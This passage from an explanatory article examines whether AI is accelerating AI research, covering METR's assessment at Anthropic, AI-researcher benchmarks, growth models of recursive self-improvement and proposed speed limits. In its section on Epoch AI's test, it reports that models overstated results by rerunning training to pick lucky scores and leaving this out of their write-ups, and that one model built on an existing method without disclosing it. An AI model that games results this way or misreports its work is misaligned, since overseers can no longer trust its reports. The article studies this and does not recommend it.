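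When a system is in daily use, even a temporary loss like this affects the people relying on it at the time. AIDE² had no check for such losses because it accepted rewrites based on a single average grade. Version 85 had a higher grade than version 47 but did worse on two of the four unseen benchmarks.

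## AI that helps build its successor

The agents in those experiments edited the code around a language model, or the training script of a very small one. AI companies now also use their best models to help build the next ones, so each round produces a new model. A round takes months, and large teams of people work alongside the AI, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress comes from AI.

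### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training Gemini

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It searches for better computer programs, using the company's Gemini language models to write them. A person supplies a starting program, some instructions and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the loop that follows:

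1. The system picks some of the better programs from its database.
2. A language model reads them and proposes changes.
3. The computer compiles each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The best programs that work correctly go into the database.

Like the archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the database keeps a variety of designs as well as the top scorers.

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a low-level routine, that multiplies large matrices when Gemini models train. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing each multiplication into blocks. According to Google DeepMind, this made the kernel 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time.

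An AI system had therefore reduced the time needed to train its own successors, and running time is a reliable external check on such gains. But the feedback was tiny. If every later generation found another 1%, training would take about 10% less time after ten generations. A 1% saving also doesn't make the next Gemini noticeably better at finding savings, since training a model for 1% longer hardly changes it.

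Saving engineers' time may have mattered more. Google DeepMind said the automated search took days, while this kind of work had taken experts weeks.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex and described it as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Staff had used early versions to debug the training run, manage the model's deployment and diagnose test results.

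This covers far more of the development process than one kernel. But it is mostly engineering support, and people still decided what to build and how to train it. The examples in OpenAI's announcement don't show how much later the model would have appeared without this help.

### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic has published several measures of how much its model Claude contributes to its research. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase.

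This percentage measures how much of the code Claude wrote, not how much faster the work got done. Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours a day writing code and four on everything else. Claude now writes all the code in minutes, but the engineer needs three hours to check it. Claude's share of the code is 100%, but the same work takes seven hours instead of eight, a speed-up of only 14%.

Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures quantity and not quality.

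In a July note, Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies. Kwa works at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and used several economic models. In all of them, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree.

A standard formula from economics shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions:

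research output = codeᵃ × other work¹⁻ᵃ

Here *a* is the importance of code in research, from 0 to 1. The table shows how much output would grow if the amount of other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting their results, stayed the same.

| Importance of code (*a*) | Output with 8 times as much useful code | Output with 4 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
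| 0.33 | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |

The last column assumes that half of the code engineers now merge is padding. Even if each researcher's output truly doubled, AI progress would not be twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking the share of research that AI performs. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* ("Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work", IT之家, 2026) describes the method.

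Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the findings on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

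By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, so Anthropic had not reached recursive self-improvement under its own narrow definition.

The steep rise may partly reflect how the scale works. A task counts as AI-led only when Claude's role passes a certain threshold. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all above it.

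The measure also leaves out time, so the 26% figure is compatible with a large speed-up, a small one or none. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be done 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If Claude also halved the time for the rest, the whole would be done 2.7 times as fast. If checking Claude's work took as long as doing it by hand, there would be no speed-up.

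Claude was also rating its own contribution, and language models tend to favour their own answers when they judge quality. Anthropic asked who had done the work rather than how good it was, but an outside check of a sample would make the result more convincing.

### What people report and what experiments measure

Asking people how much faster they work has its own problems. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median estimates of the change in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. A likely reason is that people use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing by hand.

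Controlled experiments have found even smaller effects. In METR's early 2025 study, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In METR's February 2026 update, developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both margins of error included zero. The true speed-up could be much higher, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that probably benefit most.

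Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that its models posed very little risk from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic's summary also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds. It also pointed out that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

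### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Anthropic then invited METR's researchers to study the question by reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR published the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

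Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's work at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

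The main measurement tracks the models that come out of the research, which avoids the problems of counting code. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of successive Anthropic models rose in two periods:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

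If scores had risen by 10 points a year in the earlier period and by 19 points a year since, the acceleration would be 1.9.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

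The main estimate means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The figure is lower when all developers are included, and METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

A single large jump can look like acceleration too. Suppose progress continues at 10 points a year, but one unusually large model adds 9 more points at once. The total for that year is 19 points, and the calculation gives 1.9, even though the rate is the same before and after the jump.

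In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the scores of unreleased models rule out the idea that this happened with Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026. Someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that it did. Adding the latest of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but the later period covers only about a year, so a few strong models greatly affect the result.

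### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, and everything else would have added the remaining 0.2.

This is much harder to establish than the acceleration itself, because there is no version of Anthropic without Claude to compare it with. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The 80% therefore applies to a more recent period than the 1.9, which is an average over the whole period since October 2025.

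The estimate also applies only to "well-specified tasks", where the goal is clear and success is easy to check. Benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks, and training against a reliable judge works best on them. Lorica notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

Readers outside the company can't check much of this. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and could share its main conclusions about risk.

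METR had extensive access for an outside reviewer. This included data on training, internal benchmark scores and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, according to a METR description that Mowshowitz quotes. But METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, so it relied partly on numbers Anthropic had produced.

The public version therefore relies mainly on the benchmark index, while METR also based its judgment on material that nobody else can examine. That material may strengthen the case, but METR does not treat it as conclusive. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

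Anthropic's own estimates were closer to METR's than its public statements suggested. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

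The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research. METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR said it looked to her as though they had crossed it.

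Mowshowitz had not expected the result to surprise others, but some informed observers had expected much less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### Testing AI models as researchers

If AI accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, its models might be expected to do well on tests of AI research. Two sets of such tests from 2026 gave very different results, probably because they covered different parts of the job.

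Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 unattended runs by 18 models under more favourable conditions. Each agent tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and its score was the share it closed of the gap between the starting method and the human record. Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap in 8.7 days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9% in 6.1 days. Fable 5 had closed about 41% after the first day, so the rest of the run roughly doubled its gain.

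This resembles autoresearch because the agent gets a number to improve and can check it after every attempt. It doesn't have to decide whether the goal is worth pursuing or persuade anyone that the result is meaningful.

Computing power often limits AI research, so a model that chose better experiments could be very valuable. But a model that needed half as much computing power as a human expert to reach the same result would not make research twice as fast, because people would still have to pick the problem, and a large training run would take the same amount of time whoever designed it.

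### Reinventing a method from scratch

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task set by Epoch AI, in which models had to invent a new training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with SDPO, a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models in the main test had seen the SDPO paper.

Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. It had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

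GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. The method also seemed to copy earlier ones. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The two models had finished in the opposite order on the speedrun, where Fable 5 closed more than twice as much of the gap as Sol. Doing well at improving a number therefore doesn't guarantee success at inventing a method, although Epoch's test had so few runs that the order there may be partly due to chance.

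Both models also overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, so random variation made a useless method look better. The loops in Hu and Tang's study also selected lucky results, but here the agents recognised what they were doing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out.

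This behaviour makes an automated researcher less useful, because a person has to check every result. It would be worse in a self-improvement loop, where the next round could build on a false gain.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper, but neither matched its results. Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method but stopped after several failed experiments. The difficulty seems to have been in carrying out an idea as well as in coming up with one.

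The comparison is demanding in that the researchers picked SDPO from the successes in the published literature, and most ideas that human researchers try never get that far. A human team with the same 3,000 hours of computing time might also have failed to match it. The test shows that these models could not reliably produce a good new method on demand, but it doesn't show how often people could.

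### How the tests fit with METR's estimate

The models were much better at improving a known method's score than at coming up with a new method and developing it into a sound result.

These results can be consistent with METR's estimate. At Anthropic, people still choose the questions and judge the answers, so a model that can't complete a project alone can still save them a lot of time on the steps it does well. Models also improve quickly. Owen and Bye expect that agents from a year earlier would have scored far worse on their task.

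Public tests may also lag behind what companies use internally. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of building an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. An intern usually works on a problem that someone else has chosen, and a supervisor checks the result. A system that fits this description could do assigned research, but the job title doesn't indicate how often it would succeed, how much checking it would need or how much sooner the next model would arrive.

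The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a more measurable standard. It treats self-improvement as a critical risk if AI cuts the time for a full generation of model improvement to a fifth of what it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. This is a fivefold speed-up, compared with METR's estimate of about twofold at Anthropic, but the two figures use different baselines, and METR measured benchmark scores instead of the time between generations.

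## Whether the gains would compound into rapid progress

Even if progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, it could stay at that pace, speed up further, or slow down as the easy improvements run out. Much of the disagreement is about how well the assumptions of one simple growth model fit real research.

### A model of fully automated research

The model describes a company whose AI systems do all of its AI research on a fixed supply of chips. Software quality, *S*, is how much those chips can do. Accumulated research, *K*, is all the useful research effort so far. Two equations connect them:

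*S* = *K*ʳ

research added to *K* per month = *c* × *S*

In the first equation, *r* sets how much the software improves for a given increase in research. The second equation, where *c* is a constant, assumes that software twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. This *r* differs from the ratio of gains in the round-by-round test for compounding, although both have a threshold of 1.

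The time that each doubling of *S* takes follows in four steps:

1. To double *S*, the company has to multiply *K* by 2^(1/*r*).
2. The next doubling starts from a *K* that is already 2^(1/*r*) times as large and has to multiply it by the same factor again. It therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last doubling.
3. *S* is now twice as high at every stage, so the research goes twice as fast.
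4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research as the last. The AI researchers are only twice as productive, so each doubling takes about 35% longer. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.8 times as much research, so it takes about 11% less time. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

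| Doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 8.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| 5th | 19.7 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| 10th | 87 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| All ten | about 27 years | 5 years | about 3 years |

After ten doublings, the software is about 1,000 times as good. If *r* stayed at 1.2, each doubling time would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 55 months. That is impossible because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, so *r* must eventually fall.

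*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from the research group Forethought, therefore adds a parameter for how far software is from its limits. It also adds one for the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research.

The initial speed-up matters even if *r* is below 1. Suppose automation initially makes research four times as fast, so the first doubling takes 1.5 months instead of six. With *r* at 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but each of the first five takes less than six months. Together they take about 15 months, compared with 30 at the old pace. People outside the company would see a burst of rapid improvement even though progress was slowing the whole time.

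### What researchers know about *r*

In principle, *r* can be estimated from the past. If software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, then

*r* = doublings of software quality per year ÷ doublings of research effort per year

Eth and Davidson (2025) used evidence of this kind in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* They concluded that the feedback from better AI could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements, even without more chips.

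*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates put substantial probability on values above 1, which would mean that progress accelerates, but the range is wide and includes values below 1, which would mean that progress slows.

The estimates depend on data about research effort and results, both of which the post calls "very imperfect", and a small error can change the conclusion. Suppose software quality doubles 1.2 times a year and the number of researchers doubles once a year, which makes *r* 1.2. If researchers also had more computing power for experiments, their total effort may have doubled 1.7 times a year, and *r* would be only 0.7.

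The estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* and in Eth and Davidson's paper are not independent, because both rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* objected in a comment that half the inputs to one of its main estimates came from asking five AI company employees to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence.

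Another problem is that the model describes AI doing the research with no new chips, which nobody has observed. The data come from years when people did the research and had more chips every year, so better records wouldn't fix this.

### Amdahl's law

The growth model assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do part of it, their part limits the speed of the whole. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the limit. If AI does a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast as before, then

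overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast. That part shrinks from 80 days to eight, but the other 20 days remain, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't be more than fivefold.

| Share of the work that AI does | AI works 10 times as fast | AI works 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
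|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Amdahl's law, which sceptics often cite, can also explain a sudden acceleration. Under this law, the work that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, raising its share of the work from 50% to 80% increases the overall speed-up from 2.0 to 4.8 times, while raising it from 95% to 99% increases the speed-up from about 17 to 50 times. Progress could therefore look modest until AI takes over the last few tasks.

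Under this law, if people always do 5% of the work, research can never go more than 20 times as fast, however good the AI gets. Once research reaches that limit, *K* grows at a constant rate, and each doubling of *S* takes longer than the last, even if *r* is 1.2. Progress can keep accelerating only if the share of work that people do keeps shrinking.

Checking other people's work may be hard to hand over to AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October report in Ars Technica about a study of AI coding agents. The agents produced more code, but teams did not ship more finished software, because the time saved went into human review.

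Real projects, however, are more flexible than the law assumes, because people can change how they work. Kwa's note on Anthropic's code gives an example. If other work took half of the researchers' time and all of it was necessary, faster coding could at most double the amount of useful code. Anthropic's count rose eightfold, so either much of the extra code is of little use, or researchers found ways to use more code without a matching increase in everything else. For example, they might test more ideas in code, even if they find good ones no more often than before.

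### Do faster researchers need more chips?

The growth model also leaves out experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. A simple way to include this is

research per month = labourᵃ × computing power for experiments¹⁻ᵃ

If labour doubles with each doubling of *S* while computing power stays the same, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − *a*) times as long as the one before. Progress then accelerates only if *r* exceeds 1/*a*. If labour and computing power matter equally, *a* is 0.5 and *r* must exceed 2. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last, instead of 11% less time.

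Eth and Davidson discuss two bottlenecks of this kind. Improving algorithms often takes experiments that use a lot of compute, and training a new model from scratch takes months. They expect better algorithms to ease both, because past improvements have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the software improves, the same chips can run twice as many experiments after each doubling, and the original formula applies again.

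Better software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips only if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Some ideas help a small model but fail on a large one. If researchers have to test ideas on models that use a large share of the company's chips, better software improves the models they test without letting them run more tests. Similarly, a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish training sooner can't use the same gain to train a better model.

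Another way to get more from the same chips is to choose experiments better, a skill researchers call research taste. If only one in ten experiments now leads to an improvement, a perfect judge of experiments could make progress up to ten times as fast with the same computing power. Choosing better could not speed up progress beyond that unless researchers also came up with better ideas to test.

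Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's estimate to the amount of extra labour it implies. Cotra did not take part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If computing power grows at its usual rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
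2. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so after several months the same pace takes even more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as people would provide alone.

Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12, close to Cotra's estimate. But people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

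The calculation also shows why a doubled pace is hard to maintain. The number of human researchers grows at about the same rate as before, so progress can stay at twice its old speed for a year only if AI becomes more helpful during that year.

METR's findings are evidence against experiments being a strict bottleneck, because if they were, extra AI labour would have achieved little. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who wrote that a large part of the acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

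According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this conclusion. Anthropic was also adding chips throughout the period. The findings therefore don't show how much improvements in AI could speed up research if the supply of chips stopped growing.

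### Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group changed its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, every contributor expects a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

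They define this as the point where a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the member with the shortest timelines had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The new forecast combines several methods:

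| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend the link between benchmark scores and research speed-up | July or December 2027 |
| Extend how much faster staff say they work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

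The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods use the same recent data from Anthropic. The first, second and fourth extend a trend and leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they don't require *r* to be above 1. The group could be right about when AI takes over the research even if progress slows afterwards.

The February date comes from a model that had predicted badly. Before METR's assessment, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs in which this had happened. Those runs may describe the real world well or may match it for the wrong reasons. They looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

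The result is also sensitive to the starting figures. The forecast moved later when the group kept only runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 times in May. METR itself would not be surprised if overall progress had accelerated by only 1.3 times. If AI still accounted for 80% of that increase, it would have contributed a speed-up of 1.24 times, far below the 1.7 the forecast assumes.

The group's earlier forecasts had moved in both directions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. In spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*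 (2026). By November, they calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also points out that when growth is exponential, small changes in its acceleration can change the date a lot.

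### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research without setting off runaway growth. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, which followed the release of autoresearch in March 2026, Lambert lists three conditions for recursive self-improvement. AI has to be able to keep improving itself, each improvement has to lead to a larger one, and the process can't lose efficiency as it continues. Lambert expects friction to keep all three from being met, and progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

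One source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but the best researchers combine many changes without damaging the rest of the model. If AI can't learn to do this, people will still do a share of the work, and that share will limit the overall speed-up (Amdahl's law).

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher benefits a lot from three or four agents working in parallel and may benefit somewhat from 30 or 40, but few people could come up with useful tasks for 300 or 400 every day. Copies of the same model also tend to have similar ideas. These are reasons to doubt the assumption that research speed rises in proportion to *S*. If doubling *S* makes research only 1.5 times as fast, progress accelerates only when *r* is above about 1.7.

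Cotra's figure of ten times as much labour partly answers this objection. It means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, which is more valuable than ten people each working for a day. Software that makes AI faster or smarter therefore avoids some of the waste of adding more copies, but it does not remove the limits on human supervision.

The third friction is organisational. Executives decide which projects get money and chips, and they are unlikely to let AI spend billions of dollars without supervision. Lambert thinks this will always slow progress, but only slightly.

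Lambert also quotes a summary of the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that understanding intelligence gets harder as science advances. In the growth model, this would mean a low or falling *r*. The quoted evidence is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about AI research, because the number of patents also depends on law and business practice.

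METR's finding that progress roughly doubled in speed doesn't fit well with a nearly linear trend. But the finding covers about a year and mostly well-specified tasks, the kind Lambert expected AI to get better at. Lambert writes that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential." A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster before it levels off, and one year of data can't show whether progress is following a sigmoid or an exponential.

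### Human and organisational limits

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI progress. For example, AI might find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found a faster way to test the drugs.

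The argument about slow adoption is mostly about what happens after AI improves, which the growth model doesn't cover. A slow clinical trial delays a medicine but not the next AI model. Both sides could therefore be right, because software inside an AI company could improve very quickly while hospitals, courts and schools changed slowly. Slow adoption could still affect the research indirectly, if it reduced the income that companies use to buy chips.

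Kapoor and colleagues also have an objection that applies directly to the model. They point out that most tests of AI's progress in research use tasks where success is easy to check, and they see a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended ones. In their first test, frontier agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected.

If open-ended work remains a fixed part of AI research, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up, however well AI does the rest. But the test shows only what those models could do, and the researchers plan to repeat it with newer ones. If the gap closes, their main reason for doubting fast automation will weaken, although their point about the rest of society will still apply.

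Published research has a similar gap. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that outsiders see only what the leading companies choose to publish, and those companies are probably the furthest ahead. They conclude that the need for reliable judges, the risk of collapse and the supply of computing power still limit open-ended self-improvement in every respect that can be measured.

### A wait before a new model helps build the next

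People can also slow the loop on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. In November, he proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

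Lifland (2026) quotes a proposed speed limit in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company that develops a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

The growth model suggests why such a rule might help most when progress is fastest. A three-month wait is a moderate delay if a generation takes six months to build, but it would take up most of the time if generations took only a few weeks. If each model helps build the next, there could be at most four to six generations a year, so the doubling times could no longer shrink towards zero. However, developers could still make bigger improvements in each generation, and researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

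Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects:

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The first row assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. In practice, a company might release many updates that each fall just short of "significantly" more capable. The forecasts are medians of wide ranges and come from the same family of models that failed to predict the 2026 speed-up.

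Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. It is also delaying a model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland's model suggests that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. That estimate is probably slightly too low.

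Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it should be longer. Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so it will probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the technology could bring great benefits.

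### Limits on what AI may be able to do

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different way to slow AI progress in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people. A company would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

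Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The leaders reason that even a well-intentioned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. In the growth model, each limit is a temporary ceiling on *S*. Unlike a waiting period, it would stop progress at a certain level however quickly a company got there.

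A ceiling only works if companies can measure how close they are to it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is calculated as

perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability that the model gave to the correct next piece of text

where "typical" means the geometric mean. If a model always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

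The METR staff member who commented on Pachocki's proposal thought perplexity was a better guide than computing power alone, because it also reflects improvements in efficiency. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It reflects only pretraining, not the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore keep its perplexity above the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

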